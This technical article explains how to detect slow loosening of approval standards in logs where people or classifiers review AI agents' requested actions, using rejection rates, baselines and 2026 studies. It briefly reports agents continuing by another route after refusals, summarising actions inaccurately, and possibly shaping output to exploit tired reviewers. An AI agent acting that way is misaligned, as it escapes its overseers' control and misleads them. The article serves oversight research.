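# Detecting gradual loosening in logs of oversight decisions about AI agents

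## How approval standards loosen without any reviewer noticing

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in steps and acts on other systems, for example by editing files, running commands, sending messages or moving money. Some of these actions do irreversible damage, so many organisations require approval for them. The agent submits a request, such as to delete a folder or install a package, and a reviewer, either a person or an automated checker, approves or rejects it. The decision log lists each reviewed request and the reviewer's decision. The rejection rate is the share of reviewed requests that reviewers reject, and the approval rate is the share they approve.

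An approval step protects an organisation only as long as reviewers keep refusing the requests they should refuse. Loosening means that reviewers now approve the kinds of requests they once refused. Somebody will probably notice if this happens overnight, but if it happens over two years, in a team whose members come and go, every reviewer may honestly report that nothing has changed.

### How an exception becomes the norm

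Suppose a newcomer joins a rotating team of reviewers. The written policy is to refuse "risky" requests, but that term is vague, so she reads last month's approvals to see what the team allows. She uses the riskiest one to judge where the limit is. Then an agent submits a request that goes slightly further. The difference is small and the agent's task looks legitimate, so she approves it. Nothing goes wrong, her approval enters the log, and the next newcomer learns from it.

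Suppose risk is scored from 0 to 100 and the first group of reviewers refuses everything above 50. If each new group raises that limit by two points, the eighth new group refuses only what scores above 66. Each group moved the limit by only two points, and sensible people can disagree by much more than that.

Because reviewers disagree about risk, the approval standard can loosen even if no newcomer intends to be more lenient than her predecessors. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a study of approval gates for coding agents, had reviewers label 125 agent actions by risk and found only moderate agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is complete agreement). A log from such a team will contain some approvals that most of the team would have refused, and a newcomer who looks for the riskiest approved case will pick out one of these.

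One strict colleague's refusals could in principle make other reviewers stricter, but there is some reason to expect that standards usually loosen instead. A mistaken refusal stalls a task, and somebody complains the same day. Many risky actions end harmlessly, so a mistaken approval often has no visible result. Reviewers therefore hear more about mistaken refusals, which gives them an incentive to approve. Nobody appears to have measured how strong this incentive is in agent oversight.

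Each decision is easy to defend because the reviewer can point to a nearly identical request that a colleague approved a few weeks earlier. But nobody compares the latest approval with the standard used in the first quarter, and the people who applied that standard may have left.

Safety researchers know this pattern from older fields as "normalisation of deviance", a phrase coined by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose first example was the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *Out of this world*, a comparison of surgery with NASA, recounts that engineers knew about erosion of the shuttle's O-ring seals and accepted it because it had not yet caused harm. In *System Effects*, Vaughan stressed that each decision to go on launching had made sense to the managers and engineers who made it. Anomalies turned up on every mission, so one more did not look like a warning. After the loss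 of Columbia in 2003, the accident investigation board described how NASA management had come to treat losses of foam debris as an acceptable part of shuttle flights, although these losses violated the design requirements (CAIB 2003). These cases show how standards can loosen but not how often they do, because investigators study the organisations that had the accident.

Research on hospitals gives evidence of how newcomers come to accept looser standards. An interviewee in *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out* described a clinician who joined a hospital and found its procedure for obtaining blood for transfusion looser than elsewhere. The clinician said that after a while, one simply accepts it. *The role of organizational and professional cultures in medication safety*, a literature review, describes junior nurses who felt pressure to fit in with impatient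 colleagues on drug rounds, sometimes so strongly that they gave drugs they knew were incorrect. Unlike the clinician, who stopped noticing the looser standard, these nurses recognized the problem but went along with it.

An automated checker with fixed rules does not learn from its neighbours in this way. But a checker trained on past approvals learns whatever standard those approvals reflect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) warns of such a feedback loop between degraded oversight and training.

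### Four causes of a falling rejection rate

The running example is an invented decision log. Agents submit 1,000 requests a week, or 13,000 a quarter, to a rotating team of reviewers. In the first quarter, the team rejects 8% of them, or 1,040. The rejection rate then falls by 0.25 percentage points a quarter, reaching 6%, or 780 requests, eight quarters later. If ten reviewers share the work equally, each one rejects about three fewer requests each quarter than in the quarter before, a change they would be unlikely to notice.

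The fall might have any of four causes, alone or together:

- **A looser standard.** Reviewers read requests as carefully as before but accept more risk.
- **Poorer attention.** Reviewers would still refuse the same requests if they read them properly, but they read fewer of them properly.
- **Safer requests.** The case mix, meaning the make-up of the requests by type and by risk, has changed, perhaps because a new version of the agent makes fewer reckless proposals.
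- **Different reviewers.** The reviewer mix, meaning who made the decisions and in what shares, has shifted towards more lenient people.

A short formula connects the rejection rate to what an organisation actually cares about:

rejection rate = *d* × *c* + (1 − *d*) × *f*

Here *d* is the share of requests that are dangerous, *c* is the catch rate, or the share of dangerous requests that reviewers refuse, and *f* is the share of harmless requests that they refuse. The first product is the share of all requests that reviewers refuse justifiably, and the second is the share they refuse needlessly. The formula holds for any values of the three numbers because every refused request is either dangerous or harmless.

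Suppose that in the first quarter of the invented log, 4% of requests are dangerous, and reviewers reject 80% of these and 5% of the harmless ones. The rejection rate is then 0.04 × 0.80 + 0.96 × 0.05 = 0.032 + 0.048 = 0.08, which matches the 8% in the example. Reviewers approve 104 of the quarter's 520 dangerous requests. The table shows four ways the rejection rate could reach 6%.

| Invented log | *d* | *c* | *f* | Rejection rate | Dangerous requests approved per quarter |
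|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4% | 80% | 5% | 8% | 104 |
| Reviewers refuse a quarter less of everything | 4% | 60% | 3.75% | 6% | 208 |
| Reviewers miss more dangerous requests, all else equal | 4% | 30% | 5% | 6% | 364 |
| Reviewers refuse fewer harmless requests, all else equal | 4% | 80% | 2.9% | 6% | 104 |
| Agents submit fewer dangerous requests | 1.3% | 80% | 5% | 6% | 35 |

The same two-point fall is consistent with anywhere from 35 to 364 dangerous approvals a quarter. In one row, dangerous approvals drop to a third of their earlier level, and in another they more than triple. The row with fewer needless refusals also shows loosening, since reviewers now approve requests they once refused, but most organisations would welcome that change.

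Reviewers who pay less attention can produce the same figures as reviewers who have deliberately relaxed their standard. If reviewers approve a quarter of all requests without reading them and judge the rest as before, both *c* and *f* shrink by a quarter, which gives the first of the 6% rows. The remedies differ, because a clearer policy does little for people who are too tired to apply it.

For a team, *c* and *f* are averages over its members, weighted by how many decisions each member makes, so they depend on the mix of reviewers. Suppose the strict members of the invented team refuse 10% of what they see and the lenient members refuse 5%. If strict members make 60% of the decisions, the team refuses 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 5% = 8%. If their share drops to 20%, the team refuses 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 5% = 6%, even though no member has changed their standards. The organisation is no better protected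 than if individual reviewers had become more lenient, but it needs to check the rota before retraining anyone.

### False alarms, missed changes and average run length

The rejection rate also varies by chance. With a true rate of 8%, the invented team refuses an average of 80 requests a week, but in about one week in three the count is below 72 or above 88. The first quarterly step lowers the average by two and a half refusals a week, a drop that is easy to miss amid this variation.

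A rule for raising an alarm can signal when nothing has changed (a false alarm) or fail to signal after a real shift (a missed change). Statisticians describe how a rule balances these two errors by its average run length, the mean number of decisions or periods before it signals. A good rule has a long average run length while the rate is steady and a short one after the rate shifts.

Suppose a simple rule for the invented log raises an alarm in any week with 60 refusals or fewer. If the true rate stays at 8% and requests are independent of one another, chance alone brings the count that low about once in 100 weeks, so the average run length without any change is roughly two years. At a rate of 6%, the rule signals after two weeks on average. At 7.75%, the rate after the first quarterly step, the average run length is still around 50 weeks, and the odds are about three to one that the whole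 quarter passes without an alarm. Raising the threshold to 66 refusals would cut the 50 weeks to about 11, but it would also produce a false alarm every 18 weeks or so, and people who investigate a false alarm three times a year may stop investigating alarms. Other rules detect small shifts better, but they all involve some trade-off between detecting a change sooner and raising fewer false alarms.

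### What researchers reported in 2026

Most of the 2026 literature on agent oversight is about attention. The usual term is approval fatigue, which means that people who must confirm one request after another stop looking closely at what they confirm. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Both figures are self-reported, and people tend not to notice or admit their own carelessness. The paper also warns tool makers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may only reflect fatigue. The same caution applies to newcomers who treat last month's approvals as the team's considered view.

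*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster than people can review. Reviewers come to over-trust the agents' output, repeated requests wear down their judgement until they approve by reflex, and in time they may lose the skills the work requires. The framework adds that saturation can begin long before a failure slips through. If so, an organisation that waits for an incident will learn of the problem late. This account draws on earlier research into automation and includes no new measurements.

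Fewer studies measure actual decisions. *Habituation at the Gate*, a preprint by Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), examines how people reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes that project members check before accepting) whose code an AI agent had written. It covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such requests in 2025, and compares the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%; 52% of reviewers became more approving and 28% became less so. Between the first and last tenth of reviewers' experience, the share of reviews that asked for changes, the closest measure to a rejection rate in these data, fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and written comments on the code fell by 22%.

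Because the comparison follows the same people, a change in the reviewer mix cannot easily explain the rise. General leniency doesn't fit well either, because approval of human-written code in the same repositories declined over the period. It is harder to rule out that requests became safer, since the agents' developers released updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they could not observe *d* in the identity. They found that the reviewers whose approvals rose most tended to be those whose comments dropped most. They read this as a sign of habituation, and it is some evidence for that, but better code would also give reviewers less to comment on. Their evidence that the rise tracks a reviewer's experience and not the calendar is limited, because experience and calendar time increase together for each reviewer and some reviewers' histories contain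 only ten reviews.

The study also concerns drift within individual reviewers. Its design does not address whether standards slip from one reviewer to the next, as in the hospital accounts.

A short search of preprints and the web in October 2026 found no field trial of drift detection on a log of agent-oversight decisions. Yu and colleagues came closest, but they analysed their data retrospectively and did not test whether an alarm would have caught the change as it happened. Companies may well run such monitoring without publishing the results. So far, most of the evidence on how well the methods work comes from exam marking, surgery and patent examination, where people have kept long records of repeated judgements or their outcomes. This evidence applies to agent oversight only as far as the two kinds of work are similar.

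## What to record and which rates to follow

An analyst who has only dates and decisions can plot the invented team's falling rejection rate, but she cannot tell which of the four possible causes explains it. For that she needs details recorded at the time of each decision, because nobody can reconstruct them two years later.

### The fields of a usable log

Every request that reaches a reviewer needs an entry with these fields:

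| Field | What to store | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request as shown | The text on the reviewer's screen, and the action the agent then took | Nobody can judge the request again on the same information |
| Risk class | The class, and the version of the scheme that assigned it | A fall in refusals of dangerous requests can vanish in the overall rate |
| Decision and reason | Approved, refused, sent back with a question, or approved with conditions, plus a short reason code | Refusals on safety grounds mix with refusals over quality |
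| Reviewer | A stable pseudonym for a person; the model version and instructions for an automated checker | Staff turnover looks like loosening |
| Time spent | When the reviewer opened the request and when they decided | Inattention looks like considered leniency |
| Rule in force | The version of the written policy | A deliberate change of policy looks like drift |
| Later reversal | Who reversed the decision, when and why | The team cannot learn which approvals turned out badly |

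The first field records both the agent's summary of an action and the command itself, because the two can differ. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that he had approved a request expecting one thing and the agent had done another. For this reason, Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking agents' summaries against the raw record of their actions. Reviewers can't find such mismatches in a log that contains only the summary. If the log contains only the command, a later judge works from different information than the original reviewer had.

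If reviewers assign the risk classes, the classes can drift along with the reviewers' standards. For example, reviewers who come to see package installations as routine may start to label them low-risk. The rejection rate within each class may then stay level while the team approves installations it once refused. Assigning classes by fixed written rules or with one frozen version of a classifier is safer, as is reclassifying the whole log whenever the scheme changes. Developers' habits suggest how to divide the classes. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 67.3% were less willing to approve a request that did not fit the task.

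A product name alone does not identify an automated reviewer, because the reviewer can change while the name stays the same. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier judges the agent's actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company hardened this classifier after the safety firm Apollo Research tested it with synthetic attacks, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. A log that records only "auto mode" would treat the classifier before and after this change as one reviewer, even though the standards differ.

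An approval from two years ago has had much longer to be reversed than one from last week, so a simple count of reversals makes recent decisions look better than old ones. Counting only reversals within a fixed time after each decision, such as 30 days, makes all periods comparable.

### Comparing the candidate measures

The most important rate to follow is the rejection rate within each risk class, because the overall rate can stay flat while reviewers approve more high-risk requests. Suppose 100 of the invented team's 1,000 weekly requests are high-risk, and reviewers reject 44 of those and 36 of the other 900, for an overall rate of 8%. If they later reject 26 of the high-risk requests and 54 of the others, the overall rate is still 8%, but 18 more high-risk requests go ahead every week. A few broad classes work better than many narrow ones, because the rate for a class with only a handful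 of requests a week varies too much from week to week to show a trend.

Other measures help explain a change in that rate, and some may change before it does. Mitchell and colleagues propose several under the heading of "behavioural monitoring", which means measuring the quality of oversight from how people and agents interact. Their position paper cites supporting literature but doesn't test the measures on agent logs. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to game the measures.

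Review time is the easiest of these to collect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and for reviews that do not get longer as the agent's operations become more complex. Shorter reviews alone are weak evidence, because practised reviewers read faster and a better display saves time. The second pattern, such as a team spending as long on a file deletion as on a change to production servers, is harder to explain innocently. Medians work better than means here, because a few requests left open over lunch can distort a mean.

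Reviewers' requests for more information can also indicate whether they are paying attention. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking whether reviewers ask more questions when the stakes rise, which they call an "evidence-seeking signature." They reason that a reviewer who has stopped asking questions has probably stopped reviewing. But questions, like the written comments that Yu and colleagues counted, can also become rarer because the agents' requests have improved. The approval tool also needs to let reviewers ask questions. If it has only two buttons, a reviewer with a question must either refuse a harmless request or approve a doubtful one.

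"Override" can mean several things, so a team should define it before counting. Mitchell and colleagues use it to mean a reviewer's disagreement with the agent. They suggest that reviewers may be acquiescing if overrides decline over time or as tasks get more complex. A decline over time could equally come from a better agent, but a decline with complexity is more suspicious because harder tasks should give a reviewer at least as many reasons to object. When an automated checker makes a recommendation and a person decides, the useful count is how often the person departs from it. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest having people record their own view before they see the system's recommendation. Logging that view alongside the final decision would let an analyst count how often people changed their minds after seeing the recommendation.

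Reviewers can loosen the conditions they attach to approvals while the rejection rate stays the same. A reviewer might allow a deletion only inside one folder, only after a backup, or only once. If the invented team attached such limits to 10% of its approvals in the first quarter and to 2% two years later, its agents would have gained a good deal of freedom even if reviewers still refused all the kinds of requests they had refused before.

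Three items in the inventory go beyond counting what reviewers do. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them, and auditing past decisions. They also propose testing whether an agent's style shifts as its overseers tire, for example towards more confident or more easily skimmed text. Such a shift would suggest that the agent is adapting to weak oversight or encouraging it. This test requires a record of the requests as reviewers saw them.

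### Actions that never reach a reviewer

All these measures cover only requests that somebody reviewed. If an organisation stops reviewing a kind of action, those actions disappear from the decision log, and so from both the numerator and the denominator of the rejection rate. This can happen through a standing rule that permits certain commands, a "don't ask again" button, or a mode in which the agent never asks for approval. Clicking "don't ask again" adds one approval to the log, but the hundreds of commands that may follow add no entries.

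In the table, the invented team's agents still take 1,000 actions a week of the kinds reviewers checked in the first quarter, but a new standing rule exempts 400 of them.

| Invented log, per week | Actions reviewed | Refusals | Rejection rate | Refusals per 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter, no exemptions | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 80 |
| Exempted actions resemble the rest | 600 | 48 | 8% | 48 |
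| Reviewers never refused the exempted actions | 600 | 80 | 13.3% | 80 |
| Exempted actions had drawn 60 of the 80 refusals | 600 | 20 | 3.3% | 20 |

When the exempted actions resemble the rest, the rejection rate does not move, although 32 actions a week that reviewers would have refused now go ahead. When the rule exempts only actions that nobody ever refused, the organisation has lost nothing, yet its reviewers appear to have become much stricter. The last column gives the better picture, and it follows from a simple product:

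refusals per action = share of actions reviewed × rejection rate

The team can find out which row applies by sending a random sample of exempted actions to reviewers anyway. A sample of 20 a week, or 260 a quarter, should produce about 21 refusals a quarter if the exempted actions resemble the rest, none if reviewers never refuse actions of that kind, and about 39 in the case shown in the last row.

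Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval, instead of reviewing each action, about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use a tool that heavily may have trusted it more from the start, which could explain part of the gap.

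Anthropic reported in its later post on auto mode that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt, and that this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can run other commands. The wording leaves unclear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

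These are shares of users and sessions, so they do not measure what fraction of actions went unreviewed. But they suggest that a log of permission prompts covers a shrinking and unrepresentative part of what Claude Code does.

Users reject only 3% of the permission prompts that still reach them, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, which seems likely, but people may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design rather than because they see a danger. A team that approves both should track the two rates separately, because a combined rate can change with the mix of prompts and plans even when people judge each the same way as before. At Anthropic's percentages, the combined rejection rate would be 4.8% for a log of 950 prompts and 50 plans, and 10.2% for a log of 800 prompts and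 200 plans.

### A new method of oversight, or less of it?

Anthropic argues that users change how they oversee the agent as they gain experience. Newcomers approve each action in advance and seldom step in later, while experienced users let the agent work and interrupt when something goes wrong. As evidence, it reports that experienced users approve actions automatically more often and also interrupt more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% among people with about 10 sessions. (A turn runs from the moment Claude starts working until it stops.) On this view, people need to be in a position to intervene, and requiring them to approve every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety.

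Other findings fit this account. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, 52.3% check the result at the end, and 50.5% set limits before the agent starts. A log of approvals would record none of this. An automated checker may also do better than a tired person. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product, a model graded the sessions, and users were not assigned to a mode at random. The figures compare a person with a checker, so they don't support using bypass mode, which has neither.

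There is also a good case that people are overseeing less. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* pointed out that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", even though they give agents much more freedom. If their turns also contain more actions than newcomers' turns, interruptions per action may not have risen at all, even if interruptions per turn have.

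Most interruptions may not be about safety either. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being "slow, hanging, or excessive" (17%). The next three were that users had enough help to continue alone, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their requirements. Some of the corrections may have stopped a dangerous action, but none of the five leading reasons is specifically about danger. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and that some users may have switched to automatic approval because they never liked the default setting.

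Letting an agent run is also different from watching it. In the survey where 69.2% said they interrupt agents, 40.2% said they let agents run with little active monitoring. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who only stand by lose track of what the system is doing, and so are badly placed to step in when it matters. Anthropic's data from its public API, through which other companies build their own agents, are consistent with this worry. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes found human involvement where there was none.

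Limits set in advance can miss overreach. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies participants wrote beforehand blocked less overreach than approving each action or having a model review it.

Which reading fits depends on the action. In software, a developer can often test the result and restore an earlier version, so watching and interrupting can plausibly replace many approvals. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually well suited to this, and that the shift may be slower or look different in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. When nobody can undo an action, an interruption comes too late, so giving up prior review weakens oversight however often people interrupt. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions on its API were irreversible, so keeping a reviewer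 for those should not be very burdensome if the system can identify them reliably.

Under either reading, the rejection rate now describes only part of the oversight, so a team should chart the share of actions reviewed beside it. The denominator should be every action that the first quarter's policy would have sent to a reviewer. To count these, the team needs both the decision log and the agents' full record of actions, and it must apply the old policy to the new actions. If it used the current policy instead, each exemption would shrink the denominator and the reviewed share would stay near 100%. Kinds of action that the old policy did not address need a separate line.

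The share is more useful when broken down by risk class and by how each action was allowed: by a person, by an automated checker, under a standing rule, or with no check at all. Human decisions are harder to compare over time once a checker is in place. For example, Claude Code's auto mode returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The prompts that users then see come from unusually troublesome sessions, so their rejection rate is not comparable with that of ordinary prompts from before the checker was introduced.

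Refusals can also give less protection than they appear to. One developer whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. He could not tell whether it still respected the limits he had set. Linking each refusal to what the agent did next in the same task would show how many refusals had any effect.

### How long to keep the log

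The European Union's AI Act will require some organisations to keep logs of "high-risk" AI systems. This legal category covers listed uses such as remote biometric identification (Annex III) and AI in products that fall under certain EU safety laws (Annex I). According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Deployers, the organisations that use a system, must keep the logs it generates for at least six months if they control them, according to the Commission's *Article 26* page. Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets the same minimum for providers, the companies that supply the system.

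*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed all three articles until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Guides written before this change, such as IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, still use the earlier date of August 2026. The articles apply to systems put on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

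Even then, the Act will not guarantee a usable decision log. Many coding agents will probably fall outside the high-risk category. The retention duty covers logs that the AI system generates automatically, which may not include reviewers' decisions if a separate approval tool stores them. Article 12 expressly requires a record of who verified the results only for remote biometric identification. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, sets a more useful standard. It counts a named reviewer, their authority to decide, the trigger for intervening and the route for escalation as evidence of oversight. It adds that many companies with a retention policy cannot prove that the policy covers the relevant AI systems.

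Keeping entries for only six months is far too short for a comparison over several years, because the invented team would only ever have two quarters to compare. Neighbouring quarters differ by about 33 refusals, less than the difference of a little over 40 that chance alone typically produces. The first and ninth quarters differ by 260, more than six times what chance would typically produce, but the team can make that comparison only if it keeps the first quarter's entries for at least 27 months.

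The Act allows this, since six months is a minimum and the period must suit the system's purpose. Data-protection law may require a shorter period, because the entries identify reviewers and the requests may contain customers' details or passwords. As a compromise, the team could keep weekly counts by risk class, reviewer and rule for as long as the monitoring lasts, with reviewers' names replaced by pseudonyms. It could then keep the full text of only a random sample of first-quarter requests from each risk class, with the secrets removed. The team should draw that sample before the first deletion date and include both approvals and refusals.

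## Comparing with the original baseline instead of the latest period

Even with a complete log, a team can miss loosening if it compares each period only with the one before. In the invented log, chance could easily explain the fall from one quarter to the next, but not the fall from the first quarter to the ninth.

### The same log, compared in different ways

The standard error of a rate is the typical size of its chance error. For a rejection rate *p* based on *n* independent decisions, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The difference between two periods has a larger standard error, because chance affects both of them:

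standard error of the difference = √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

For the first two quarters this gives √(0.08 × 0.92/13,000 + 0.0775 × 0.9225/13,000), or about 0.33 points. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives *z*, here 0.25/0.33, or about 0.75. By convention, a difference is significant at the 5% level only if *z* is beyond 1.96 in either direction. The first and ninth quarters differ by 2 points, and the standard error is √(0.08 × 0.92/13,000 + 0.06 × 0.94/13,000), or about 0.32 points, so *z* is about 6.3.

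| Invented log | Rejection rate | *z* against previous quarter | *z* against average of previous four quarters | *z* against first quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 2 | 7.75% | 0.7 | – | 0.7 |
| Quarter 3 | 7.5% | 0.8 | – | 1.5 |
| Quarter 4 | 7.25% | 0.8 | – | 2.3 |
| Quarter 5 | 7% | 0.8 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Quarter 7 | 6.5% | 0.8 | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| Quarter 9 | 6% | 0.8 | 2.7 | 6.3 |

A real log would be less regular, and one of the eight quarter-to-quarter comparisons might cross 1.96 by chance. The team would probably treat that as one odd quarter, and the next comparison would start from the lower rate.

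Real drift can be uneven. Yu and colleagues divided each person's code reviews into tenths, from earliest to latest, and found that the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. But it fell in three of the nine steps between neighbouring tenths, and the largest rise in a single step was 5.2 points. With roughly 1,140 reviews in each tenth, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 2 points between neighbours. The overall rise of 14.5 points is about seven times that, though the true margin is smaller because repeated reviews by the same people are not fully independent.

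### How a rolling baseline absorbs slow drift

A fixed baseline keeps the same reference data, while a rolling baseline moves forward as new data arrives. In their survey of methods for monitoring data streams, *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023) also describe a growing window, which keeps its starting point and adds each new observation. They warn that a badly chosen split between old and new data can hide drift, because each window is an average. However, they cite theoretical work suggesting that this is not a problem in practice.

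If the rejection rate falls steadily by *s* points a quarter and the baseline is the average of the previous *w* quarters, the latest quarter is always *s*(*w* + 1)/2 points below the baseline. With a rolling year, the invented team would see a gap of 0.25 × 5/2 = 0.625 points, however long the decline continued. Against the first quarter, the gap grows by 0.25 points each quarter. A baseline that averages all earlier quarters gives a gap between these two. In the ninth quarter, that average is 7.125%, so the measured drop is 1.125 points, compared with two points against the first quarter.

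The rolling-year comparison does detect the decline here, with a *z* of about 2.5 against the conventional threshold of 1.96. But if the rejection rate fell half as fast, *z* would stay near 1.2 and the team might never get an alarm. Comparing with the first quarter instead would push *z* past that threshold in the seventh quarter. Shorter windows do worse than the rolling year, and comparing each week with the previous one does worst.

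Rolling baselines are better suited to sudden changes. If the rate dropped from 8% to 6% in one quarter, a comparison with the previous quarter would show it immediately, and gradual changes in the agents' work over earlier years would not distort the result. But a quarter later, the team would be comparing 6% with 6%, so anyone who missed the first alarm would not get another. It makes sense to run both comparisons. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) uses both types of reference in a study of drift in e-commerce data, with a moving reference for one dataset and a fixed reference from before the drift for another.

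A product can also have a moving reference built in. Nomotic's *Bidirectional Drift Detection*, a vendor's documentation page, describes a profile of each agent's expected behaviour. The profile starts with 50 invented observations, which the agent's actual behaviour gradually outweighs. If each real action counts as one observation, the invented ones make up only 5% of the profile's weight after 950 actions. Nomotic has a separate monitor for the agents' reviewers, but if a reviewer profile were built the same way, a loosened standard would gradually become its baseline.

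### Choosing and storing the baseline

A baseline must contain enough decisions to give a precise rate. The standard error of an 8% rate is √(0.08 × 0.92/13,000), or 0.24 points, with the first quarter's 13,000 decisions, and 0.86 points with a single week's 1,000. A team whose true rate was 8% could easily record anything from 6.3% to 9.7% in a one-week baseline, which is enough to hide the whole two-point fall.

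A longer baseline is more precise, but the rate has more time to drift during it. Because the invented team's rate was already falling, using the whole first year would lower the baseline to 7.625%. In the fifth quarter, *z* would be 2.5 against that baseline, compared with 3.1 against the first quarter alone. By the ninth quarter, *z* would be slightly higher against the longer baseline, at 6.8 compared with 6.3. A quarter is a reasonable compromise for a log of this size, but a team with 100 requests a week would need a much longer baseline.

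The team should then check that the baseline period was stable. *SPC charts*, a guide from NHS Education for Scotland, advises health teams to freeze a baseline only if it contains no sign of unusual variation. It recommends at least 20 points for its general-purpose chart, which plots individual measurements. A quarter has only 13 weeks, but the normal spread on that chart has to be estimated from the points themselves, whereas the formula above gives the expected spread of a rejection rate if decisions are independent.

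In the invented log, weekly refusals should have a standard deviation of about 8.6 around their average of 80. A much wider spread suggests that something changed within the quarter or that requests arrive in clusters, as when one agent submits 30 nearly identical deletions. Clustered requests provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If the standard deviation were twice what the formula predicts, every standard error in this section would double and the ninth quarter's *z* would fall to about 3.

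Comparing the two halves of the baseline quarter can catch a sudden jump but not slow drift. At 0.25 points a quarter, the halves would differ by about 0.125 points, while chance alone typically produces a difference of 0.48 points. No check on the log can reveal drift from before the log began. If the invented team had started recording in the ninth quarter, its baseline would be 6%, and the log would not show the earlier drop of two points.

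Besides the baseline rate, the team should store the written policy as it stood on the first day, including its definitions of terms such as "risky", and a fixed set of real requests, exactly as reviewers saw them, with the decisions and reasons. Later reviewers can then judge the same cases afresh, which they could not do with only a rate. Most of the cases should be close to the limit, because almost any reviewer will refuse a request to wipe a production database. The people who wrote the policy should also record what they think the right answer is in each case, separately from what reviewers decided. If reviewers approved a third of the requests that the policy's writers would refuse, the standard in use had probably already loosened, or the policy was never clear.

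Automated checkers need frozen cases too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that fixed rules drift when the policy or the format of logged events changes, and that a model used as a judge can drift when the model, its interpretation of the instructions or the mix of cases changes. Running the frozen cases through the old and new versions of a checker before switching shows which answers differ, if the old version still works.

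### What an uncertain baseline does to false alarms

An error in estimating the baseline average affects every later alarm. An earlier example used a rule that signals in any week with 60 refusals or fewer, which is 20 below the true average of 80. In practice nobody knows the true average, so the team would set the threshold 20 below its baseline average. The table compares baselines that are about one standard error too high or too low.

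| Baseline (invented log, true rate 8%) | Weekly refusals in baseline | Alarm at or below | Average weeks between false alarms | Average weeks to signal if the rate falls to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate known | 80 | 60 | about 100 | 2 |
| One quarter, slightly high | 82 | 62 | about 55 | under 2 |
| One quarter, slightly low | 78 | 58 | about 220 | 2 |
| One week, high | 88 | 68 | 11 | 1 |
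| One week, low | 72 | 52 | about 2,800 | 6 |

Errors of this size are common. One team with a one-week baseline gets a false alarm every 11 weeks. Another, with the same true rate and rule, goes more than 50 years without one but takes three times as long as intended to detect the fall to 6%.

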